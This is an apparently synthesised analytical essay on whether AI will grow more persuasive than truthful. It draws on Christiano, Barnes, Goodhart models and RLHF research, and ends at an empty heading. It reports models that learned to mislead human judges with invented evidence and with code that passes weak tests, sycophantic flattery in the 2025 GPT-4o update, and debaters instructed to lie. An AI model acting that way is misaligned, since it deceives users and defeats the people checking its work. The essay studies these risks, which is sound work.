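# Whether AI will become better at persuading people than at helping them find the truth

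## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Changing what people believe and helping them find out what is true are different tasks for an AI system that converses with them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the example of a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. An AI that has to get Bob to vote for Alice can try one appeal after another and keep whatever works, because Bob's stated intention shows the effect of each one. Suppose the AI instead has to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether she would help bring about the kind of society he wants. Bob may finish that conversation in favour of Alice, against her or still unsure, and none of those outcomes shows whether the AI helped him.

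Some researchers infer that AI's ability to persuade people will grow faster than its ability to inform them. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, uses the phrase "super-persuasive but not super-truthful" for the AI that would result. People who make this inference do not all mean the same thing by it, and whether it holds depends a good deal on which version they mean.

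The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build them in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how text continues, using an immense amount of it. This gives the model broad knowledge and fluency but little tendency to answer questions well. Post-training then shapes how it answers. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards it for answers that pass a check, such as a correct sum or working computer code. Developers therefore already train models on both human approval and outside tests, but outside tests exist only for some questions.

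### Persuading, manipulating and informing

Researchers use "persuasion" more neutrally than people do in everyday speech, where it can sound slightly disreputable. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could, in principle, resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how people decide. They concede that there may be no clear line between the two. An advocate who selects only the true facts that favour one side, for example, is hard to classify.

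Persuasion can lead people toward the truth as easily as away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. When the researchers told the model to argue against the theory, belief in it fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale. When told to argue for it, the model raised belief by 13.6 points. Nearly all the theories were false, so the instructions largely determined whether the model made people's beliefs more or less accurate.

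Informing, by contrast, means bringing the person closer to the truth. That definition is usable when someone knows the truth, but it is harder to apply to Bob's question of whether Alice deserves his vote. The philosopher Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts an AI's statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think, and as manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. This test covers statements that mislead without being false, such as a politician saying only that some people may pay more tax when he knows that everyone will. By the same standard, an AI informs Bob if it moves him toward the view he would hold under those conditions. This definition doesn't require anyone to settle first whether Alice deserves his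 vote.

The test measures agreement with what Bob would believe if he had all the evidence and a free month, and he might still be wrong. Tarsney accepts this limitation on purpose, because an AI that steered people toward whatever was objectively right would, on disputed matters, be steering them toward what its developers or regulators took to be right.

Much therefore depends on the kind of question. A question is checkable if people can confirm its answer by proof, test, measurement or later events, such as how Alice voted on last year's budget or whether she will win. A question is contested if informed people disagree about it and no accepted check settles it, such as whether her programme would make for a better society. Public disagreement alone does not make a question contested. Many people doubt the moon landings, but informed people agree that they happened. A checkable question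 may also still be unchecked when people need the answer. A forecast can be checked only on the day of the event, which is too late for a reader who must decide the week before. Most political questions combine checkable facts with a contested judgement based on them.

### How studies measure persuasion and accuracy

Persuasion is easier to measure than help in finding the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. For example, if both groups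 start at the same average, and the control group finishes at 50 and the other group at 62, the effect is 12 points. The control group lets researchers separate persuasion from changes that come from answering the same question twice.

There are two different measures of accuracy, and they are easy to confuse. The first grades what the AI wrote. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims from persuasive conversations on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample, and their scores correlated closely with the model's (0.84). This method works at very large scale, even on political topics, because contested positions rest on checkable claims. But it doesn't measure what readers come to believe.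 Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that reports an endless run of real crimes by members of one group. Every report passes the fact-check, but the audience comes away with a false picture of how often that group offends.

The other measure grades the person. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and short-term forecasts, with two options per question. A persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a similar design with puzzles in physics, probability and logic. They chose hard puzzles, on which students in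 a trial run got 47% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Grades for the text and the person can differ in either direction. In one of their transcripts, for example, a human adviser uses mistaken reasoning to talk a participant into the correct answer.

Counting the people who end up with the right answer comes much closer to measuring what "informing" means, but researchers can do it only where the right answer is known. They can measure persuasion on any question, including whether to vote for Alice. The worry about AI and truth is greatest on contested questions, where the studies have good data on persuasion and, at best, indirect data on accuracy.

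### What an argument's success is worth as evidence

Two rates can measure both how persuasive an AI is and how well it helps people find the truth: how often it convinces people when the claim it argues for is true, and how often it does so when the claim is false. The gap between these rates is the AI's truth advantage. A listener can also use the two rates to work out how much more likely a claim is to be true, given that the AI has convinced them of it.

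Suppose it argues for 200 claims, half of them true, and the listener has no idea which. She starts at 50% on each. The AI convinces her of 80% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. She now believes 80 true claims and 60 false ones, 140 in all, and 80 out of 140 is 57%. In the notation of probability theory, with T for "the claim is true" and C for "the argument convinced her":

P(T given C) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

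So an argument that persuaded her should have moved her from 50% to about 57%. She very likely feels much surer than that. If the AI also convinces her of 80% of the false claims, she believes 80 true claims and 80 false ones, and her confidence should stay at 50%. The blogger Scott Alexander describes reaching this conclusion from experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had found a work of pseudohistory utterly convincing, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He reasoned that when false arguments sound as good as true ones, sounding good is no evidence of truth, and the right response is to keep one's prior belief.

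Only the ratio of the two rates matters here (80 to 60, or four to three). If the AI improves until it convinces her of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, it conveys more truths than before, but when it convinces her of a claim, she should be only 51% confident that it is true. A system can therefore get better at persuading people of true claims and still become less informative, if its success with false claims grows proportionally more.

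In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. By the same arithmetic, someone who thought an answer 50% likely to be right should raise that to about 66% on learning that Claude had persuaded a person of it, and to about 71% if a human had. Claude was more persuasive than humans whether the answer was right or wrong, but its success was weaker evidence that the answer was right. These rates overstate the effect of persuasion because they include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. If people working alone got 70% of the questions right, a persuader who said nothing would score 70% when assigned right answers and 30% when assigned wrong ones. Some of the gap between the two rates comes from what the quiz takers already knew,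 and only a comparison with people who answered alone can separate that from the effect of the argument.

The 50% starting point is also an assumption. If nine in ten of the claims an AI argues for are true, a listener who knows this can be 90% confident in a claim before hearing the argument. If the AI persuades at the same 80% rate whether a claim is true or false, its arguments add nothing to that confidence, but she is still justified in believing the claim because of the AI's record. On contested questions there is no agreed record, so she has only the arguments to go on.

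### Four readings of the claim

"AI will be better at persuading than at finding the truth" can mean at least four things. Each needs its own evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The claim may mean that AI will surpass human experts at persuading people before it surpasses them at informing people. To test this, researchers would run contests between AI and experts at both tasks and note which the AI wins first. The persuasion half of this test is well advanced, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. In the informing contests, AI and experts would compete to leave people with correct answers. Liu and colleagues' truthful rounds resemble such a contest, and Claude won them narrowly, but its opponents were paid online participants with no special expertise. Informing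 people also requires both finding the answer and communicating it, and AI could surpass experts at either one well before the other. Even a clear result might matter little, because the claim would be true even if AI surpassed experts at persuasion only two months earlier.

Others mean that persuasion will improve faster, whatever the starting points. This is a claim about differential progress, in which one capability advances faster than another and changes the balance between them. The evidence would come from giving successive models the same tests of both. The results would need a common scale, because three points of belief change and three points of fact-check accuracy are not equal amounts of progress. The rates at which models convince people of true and false claims provide one, but the two rates have different room to rise. A rate of 89% for true claims can rise only 11 points,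 while a rate of 46% for false claims can rise 54. The truth advantage could therefore shrink simply because the rate for true claims is near its ceiling. That would be bad for listeners whatever the cause, but it would be weak evidence of which skill had advanced more.

A third possibility is that the same amount of training improves an AI's ability to persuade people more than its ability to help them find the truth. The ideal experiment would take two copies of one model, reward one for changing minds and the other for leaving people with correct beliefs, use the same amount of data and computing power for each, and measure both copies on both outcomes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment. They built a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, used it to select what the AI said, and then checked the effect on accuracy.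 They did not build a counterpart that selected for truth. A full test would also have to treat checkable and contested questions separately, because if a little training made a model more truthful on mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, that would not show that the same amount of training would help Bob.

Finally, the claim may be that the AI systems people actually use convince them more than they inform them. Laboratory persuasion studies are only loosely relevant to this claim, because in most of them the researchers instruct the model to persuade. Ordinary users mostly ask ChatGPT for information or practical guidance, according to research that Jones, Wong and colleagues cite. A better test would measure people's beliefs before and after normal use, on questions with known answers, and compare the results with what they would have believed had they looked elsewhere. Hackenburg,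 Wagner and colleagues stress that last comparison, since much of the political advocacy that AI might displace is itself selective or misleading. Experiments could support the overtaking, speed and effort claims without settling this one, because a developer can instruct a highly persuasive model to stick to what is accurate. The number of users also matters, since a mediocre persuader used by hundreds of millions of people could mislead more of them than a much better one with few users.

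## Why would persuasion be easier to train than correctness?

Machine learning works well wherever someone can score an AI's attempts. The developer has the AI make thousands of attempts, reinforces whatever scored well, and repeats. It is much easier to score an AI on whether it wins Bob's vote for Alice than on whether it helps him judge her. The argument that AI will become better at persuasion than at helping people find the truth starts from this difference, and most of the disagreement is about how much it matters.

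### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder-to-measure goals people care about. His first example is "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true". Others include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and making someone feel less uncertain versus giving them more knowledge.

He argues that there are two ways to reach a goal that is easy to measure over a short time. One is trial and error. The other is to build a model that predicts how a person will behave, then search for actions that should succeed according to the model. Both can work without anyone understanding why, as long as the goal can be measured. When it can't, someone has to understand what the AI is doing and why it should turn out well, even to learn from the data. Machine learning makes both methods far more powerful,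 so it widens the existing gap between how well we can pursue measurable goals and how well we can pursue others. Society's institutions already favor what they can measure.

The last step makes this a claim about AI in particular, since politicians could measure votes more easily than good government long before computers. Christiano had made the comparison more precisely a year earlier, in the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He suggested that AI might have a larger advantage over humans on tasks with rapid feedback than on tasks without it, which could be true even if AI surpassed people at both. The remark was brief, and he answered "Not usefully" when Wei Dai asked whether he had written the idea up anywhere.

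In the same discussion, Wei Dai described an AI that honestly tells its user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, they should probably hold a value they don't currently hold. It offers to go through the arguments for and against. But its understanding is skewed because it gives certain types of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be easy to follow have the side effect of making the arguments very convincing. The user can ask plenty of questions, get honest answers, notice nothing wrong and still be persuaded to adopt a mistaken value. Wei Dai thought the same could happen with a belief about facts.

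The AI in this example has become better at explaining arguments than at weighing them, without anyone lying or trying to manipulate people. Users' reactions can teach it to explain things clearly, but not which arguments deserve more weight. Wei Dai wanted an AI to be as competent in moral philosophy, probably the hardest case, as in science or persuasion. Christiano accepted that the problem was real but ranked it well below building AI that tries to help people in the way they want. He also pointed out that people who have to answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without an AI.

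### What feedback costs

Beth Barnes made the argument more concrete in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Suppose a developer pays people $20 an hour to chat with an AI for ten minutes and then report their opinions. Each chat costs about $3.33, so $100 million buys 30 million chats. The AI can also start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and the attitude a person expresses during the chat gives an early hint of whether the persuasion is working. Even if the developer waits several days before asking for the person's opinion, this training is much easier than teaching an AI to act in the world over months or years.

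Training an AI to explain things correctly is harder to scale, because the person who hears an explanation usually can't tell whether it's right. Barnes argues that the developer needs experts in the subject to check it. If an expert charged $100 an hour and spent half an hour on each explanation, the same $100 million would buy two million checks, a fifteenth as many.

Feedback on persuasion comes quickly, and almost anyone can give it. Feedback on correctness can lack either advantage. A forecast is easy to check, but only after the event. An expert can check a medical explanation the same day, but must be paid. Nobody can grade an answer to whether Alice deserves Bob's vote as correct or incorrect. On some other questions, correctness is easier to measure than persuasion, because a computer can test a program or check a formal proof with no human involved, while testing persuasion requires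 a person to persuade. Persuasion should therefore be easier to train than correctness on some questions and harder on others, and the argument doesn't support a conclusion about truth in general.

Developers could make a persuasive AI without intending to. Barnes expects that training an assistant on simple customer feedback will tend to produce one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms their misconceptions. Customers rate an answer by their impression of it, and an answer can make a good impression by being right or by being appealing.

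### What happens when judges pick the best answer

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general problem as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. A small model helps to show when it becomes useless and when it becomes harmful.

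Suppose a judge gives every answer a score

s = t + a

where t is how true the answer is and a is its appeal, meaning everything else that impresses the judge, such as confidence, fluency and flattery. Across the answers an AI might give, t and a each follow a bell curve, and they are independent, so knowing how appealing an answer is tells you nothing about how true it is. The AI writes 100 answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the values spread). The winner's extra score then divides between truth and appeal in proportion to their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations.

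If truth has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal 0.5, the score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The winner then scores 2.51 × 1.12, or about 2.8, above average, and truth accounts for four fifths of that lead. If appeal instead has a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores about 5.6 above average, but truth accounts for only one fifth of the lead.

| What sways the judge | Gain in truth | Gain in appeal | Truth's share of the gain |
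|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 2.51 | 0 | 100% |
| Mostly truth (appeal varies half as much) | 2.24 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Mostly appeal (appeal varies twice as much) | 1.12 | 4.49 | 20% |

Truth rises in every row. Even a judge swayed far more by appeal than by truth ends up with a truer answer than a random pick would have given. But appeal rises four times as much, and choosing from more answers doesn't change that ratio. With 10,000 answers to choose from, truth rises by about 1.72 and appeal by about 6.89. So persuasion can improve faster than truthfulness even if every new system is more truthful than the last. The judge in the bottom row is also likely to overrate the answer she picked, because only 1.12 of the 5.61 points by which it impressed her came from its being true.

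Selection lowers truth only when true answers are much less appealing than false ones, which here means that the correlation between t and a is below −(standard deviation of t ÷ standard deviation of a). In the bottom row, that threshold is −0.5, and a correlation of −0.7 would make the winning answer about 0.68 points less true than average. In the middle row, the threshold is −2, which no correlation can reach, so truth can't fall there. A correlation below −0.5 seems unlikely across ordinary questions, where mistakes often make an answer sound worse. It is easier to imagine on questions where the honest answer is unwelcome or is "nobody knows".

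The model is much simpler than real training. In it, the judge's score reflects both truth and appeal. If she can't perceive truth at all, t drops out of the score, and choosing the best of 100 answers no longer favors truer ones. The pool of answers is also fixed, whereas training changes what an AI produces, so later rounds can reach kinds of answer that were never in the original pool, including ones that exploit a mistake this particular judge makes. And in the model, an answer can gain appeal without becoming less true.

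### When truth and appeal compete

The last omission matters most because it can make truth fall, rather than just rise more slowly. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth studies what happens when someone with limited resources maximises a *proxy*, a simplified stand-in for what they value. He starts from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If the proxy leaves out some of the things that matter, and everything requires resources, maximising the proxy eventually drives all the omitted things to their lowest possible level, because any resources still used on them could go to raising the proxy. One of his examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. This helps its research at first, but eventually the staff flood journals with variations on the same paper.

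In Neth's simplest illustration, happiness and beauty share a budget, and each further point of either doubles the amount that quality uses. The same setup can represent an AI's answer, with truth and appeal replacing happiness and beauty. A level of x uses 2 to the power x units, and the answer has 20 units in total. It starts with 3 points each of truth and appeal, which use 8 + 8 = 16 units and leave 4. If the judge counts truth and appeal equally, the best-scoring answer has 3.32 points of each, so truth rises. If she counts appeal double, the best-scoring answer has 2.74 points of truth and 3.74 of appeal, so her score rises from 9 to about 10.2 while truth falls. If she notices only appeal, truth falls to zero.

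How closely real answers resemble this has to be tested. Some changes make an answer more appealing without making it less true, and clearer writing may even make it truer. Other changes improve one at the expense of the other. In a 200-word reply, a vivid story takes space that a qualification could have used, and a sentence can't sound certain and also convey the right amount of doubt. A crude model has room to improve on both, so early training may raise truth and appeal together, and the trade-off may appear only after the easy gains are gone.

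Neth shows that maximising a proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now if at least one quality the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and losing that quality entirely would outweigh any gain in the proxy. Both conditions plausibly hold for truth in an adviser's answers. But his results concern the long run and give no rate of decline, so a developer can't use them to predict whether the harm would start after a week of training or never start in practice.

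One sensible response is to watch for the decline and stop. Christiano expects people to cope this way for a while, noticing problems and improving the measures, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to follow. Neth likes the idea of stopping when things get worse, and observes that it requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling. People may well have that sense about step counts and health, but it is much less safe to assume with persuasion, because someone convinced by a false answer will report that things are going well.

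### Are people that easy to persuade?

The argument so far assumes that training could make AI much more persuasive. Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to doubt this. Our ancestors had much to gain from manipulating each other and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. She adds that political canvassing seems to have small effects and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She also notes that MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, achieved little, though she suspects it was badly run.

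Barnes answers that this mostly concerns short encounters with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, over hundreds of hours. Human persuaders can't give that much personal attention to millions of strangers, but an AI companion or assistant could. It wouldn't have to convince anyone permanently in one sitting, as long as people trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off. Even so, Barnes gave only a 30% chance that an AI assistant with this kind of influence over about half its users would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and she called her numbers "very made-up".

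The objection that people evolved to resist manipulation is a better argument about how far persuasion can go than about how easily an AI can learn it. If people are hard to manipulate, training would quickly find the few methods that work and then run out of improvements, and truth-finding could catch up. Evolution also gives a reason to expect AI to surpass people at proofs before persuasion, because the pressures that made humans wary should also have made them good at persuading, while proving theorems would have helped our ancestors little. Still, champion debaters have lost to AI at persuasion in text conversations.

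### Is persuasion really cheap to measure?

Each of the thirty million chats records only what a person said just after the conversation. Barnes concedes that this is a poor training signal, because it is short-term and people don't always believe what they say they believe. Lasting change that affects how someone acts is harder to observe, and measuring it takes follow-up surveys or long records of how people use a product. Persuasion, too, is therefore trained on a proxy, and an AI trained on opinions reported after ten minutes may become good at getting people to agree politely without changing their minds.

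Developers can cut the cost by replacing people with a model that predicts their reactions, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did when they used a reward model to choose their AI's replies. A reply can score well because it would persuade people or because the model's prediction is too high, and picking the best of a very large number of replies favours both kinds. An AI trained for long enough on simulated listeners could therefore become much better at persuading them than at persuading real people.

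This objection weakens the premise but doesn't overturn it. If the predictor standing in for real people stops matching how they respond, the developer can find out by testing some replies on real people, and then correct it. Testing costs a few dollars per conversation, and rather more with a follow-up a month later. A stand-in for truth can become inaccurate in the same way, but on a contested question the developer has nothing to test it against.

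### Could better reasoning help with both?

In a comment on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already chase what they can measure, so it isn't obvious why AI would make this worse. He argued that if current systems can't pursue goals that are hard to measure, that is a limitation of today's methods, and a system with general intelligence should be able to. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to have this limitation. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, given that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, expected people to use capable AI to improve their own reasoning, which would help them keep up.

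An AI that learns to reason on mathematics and programming, where computers can check its work, may carry those habits over to questions where they can't. Weighing evidence about a tax reform has something in common with finding the flaw in a proof. If this transfer is strong, training on checkable questions would also improve reasoning about contested ones, and the shortage of feedback on those would matter much less than Christiano's argument suggests.

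But better reasoning also improves persuasion, because it helps an AI work out what a listener cares about and which objection they will raise next. An AI's ability to work out the truth is also separate from its tendency to say it. *Risks from AI persuasion* includes, among its more pessimistic scenarios, one in which assistants understand a great deal but use their sophistication to model users and tell them what they want to hear. Their reasoning ability would have transferred well, but the reward for pleasing people would still have shaped their answers. So the disagreement is about whether honesty transfers along with skill, from questions where a developer can reward it to questions where nobody can.

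### Can developers buy better judges?

If experts can tell which answers are true, developers can pay them to judge, and the selection model suggests that this can be worthwhile even at high rates. The judge most swayed by appeal gained 1.12 points of truth by picking from 100 answers, while an expert who saw only truth would gain 1.16 by picking from five. At $3.33 each, the 100 ordinary judgements cost $333, so the expert is worth hiring at up to about $67 an answer. The expert's advantage grows with scale, because each additional answer to pick from adds less than the last. Fifteen expert judgements match 10,000 ordinary ones. The case for experts is much weaker where appeal sways ordinary judges only a little, since it then takes about 50 expert judgements to match 100 ordinary ones.

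No real expert is that good. Experts can also be swayed by a well-made argument, and they disagree on contested questions, so the developer has to decide which of them to believe. On technical subjects, though, the calculation counts against a simple version of the training argument, because thirty million cheap judgements aren't necessarily worth more than two million good ones.

Whether developers will want to buy them depends on whether they help attract and keep customers. Competition probably rewards reliable advice where customers find out that bad advice was bad, because people will drop an assistant that gets train times wrong or writes code that doesn't run. Where customers don't find out, they choose the highest s, as other judges do. In the example above, the expert's choice and the ordinary judge's choice are about equally true, but a customer with ordinary tastes would score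 them 1.16 and 5.61. A firm that trained only on expert judgements would do badly with such customers, while one that used experts to judge accuracy and customers to judge style might do well.

Barnes describes how reliability on everyday matters could even make things worse. She imagines an assistant that sounds wise and is highly competent wherever its users know the right answer, so they also turn to it when they don't know the answer and let it summarise the news for them. In her more hopeful scenario, independent groups set standards for truthfulness and certify the AI systems that meet them, and most people choose certified systems. These systems keep people's confidence partly by reporting what different groups say about a disputed question instead of answering it.

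## Has training on human approval made models more convincing than correct?

Developers have trained language models on people's ratings for several years, so researchers can check whether this has made models better at seeming right than being right. The evidence comes from experiments and one well-documented commercial mistake.

### How ratings become behaviour

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) breaks reinforcement learning from human feedback into steps. People rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer combines their rankings and uses them to train a reward model, which can score answers nobody has rated. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it more often writes answers that the reward model scores highly.

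*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what score the reward model gives it. The language model is trained only on that score, which can contain errors from two sources. A hurried rater may miss a subtle mistake or approve an answer because it sounds confident. The reward model learns from such ratings, so it inherits the rater's weaknesses and adds some of its own.

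A small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user has made a mistake, where an answer can either go along with the mistake or correct it. In the usual statistical model of ratings, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. In its idealised form, training then reweights the model's answers like this:

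new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to one, and that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, as do all corrections. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that went along with the mistake 20% of the time before training does so 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. If the raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, training at β = 10 would have cut agreement from 20% to less than 1%.

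The direction therefore depends on which kind of answer the reward favours. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Although the reward favoured correction more often than agreement, a model trained by reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than the version it started from.

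### The 2024 experiment and its flaws

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval would lead models to mislead people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, and then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

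The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their answers more often, including the wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

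In the second row, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that judges typically wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

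The code behind this result has serious problems, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that approval teaches models to persuade without teaching them to be right. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which in most cases removed the text the language model needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Because the language model rarely had the information to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

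Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model that had time to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they left out text as the original experiment had, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges. The original team replied that developers often shorten texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to read it.

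That is a fair description of some rating work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about training in which raters can check the source. They are better evidence about cases where neither the model nor the rater has the information that would settle the question. The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the effect.

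*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language can rise together. Training on human feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The paper measured this language in the model's answers, so the increases don't show how many readers came away with false beliefs.

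### Rewarding persuasion and truth side by side

Reedi's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, compared the two objectives directly, using debates between language models. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) published a later version of the study as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*.

Two copies of a model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A third copy, the judge, hadn't seen the story and picked the answer it found more convincing. The researchers changed only the debaters' instructions and never retrained the models. They started with 35 instructions, ranging from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You lie". In the persuasion tournament, they scored instructions on winning debates, whether or not the winning side was right. In the truth tournament, they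 scored pairs of instructions on whether the debates led the judge to the correct answer. After each round, they discarded the worst half and had a model write new instructions based on the rest. They ran 20 rounds with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

They then compared performance on the training questions with performance on new ones. The drop on new questions was usually smaller for the persuasion strategies than for the truth strategies, by as much as 13.94 percentage points. The largest difference came from the smallest model with only three training questions, where each question was worth a third of the training score. With 100 training questions, the drop was smaller for persuasion by 0.6 points on the smallest model and 3.2 on the largest, but smaller for truth by 1.6 points on the middle one.

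A smaller drop can come with lower accuracy. A student who gets 90% on practice papers and 78% in the exam drops 12 points, but still does better in the exam than one who gets 60% on both. The comparison may also have mixed two measures. Reedi defines the drop in terms of accuracy, but describes measuring how often the persuasion strategies won and how often the truth strategies led to correct answers. Harder questions lower accuracy, but they needn't lower the average win rate, because every debate still has a winner.

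Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion strategies often matched or beat truth strategies in accuracy on new questions. In one run, the instructions that won more debates also tended to produce more correct verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers deliberately kept one group of those instructions bad, which probably inflated the correlation. In another run, the deceptive instructions overtook the logical ones in the last two rounds.

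Choosing strategies for persuasiveness did little visible harm to accuracy here, which is some evidence against the idea that the two objectives must conflict. But the judges were language models, and every persuader faced an opponent that had read the same story and could expose a false claim. Someone asking a single assistant for advice usually has no such opponent, and debate may be useful for oversight because it provides one.

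### When users do the rating

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward it because an agreeable answer can seem kinder, or because they may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The researchers haven't tested this prediction, but ChatGPT users do rate answers to their own prompts, and OpenAI has trained models on those ratings.

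In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

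OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The user trial measured whether people liked the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

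This is better evidence about commercial training than the 2024 experiment, because it involved a real product and nobody set out to produce the problem. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects. It also shows that a developer can notice and reverse the problem within days, at least when the flattery is this obvious.

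### Are newer models less sycophantic?

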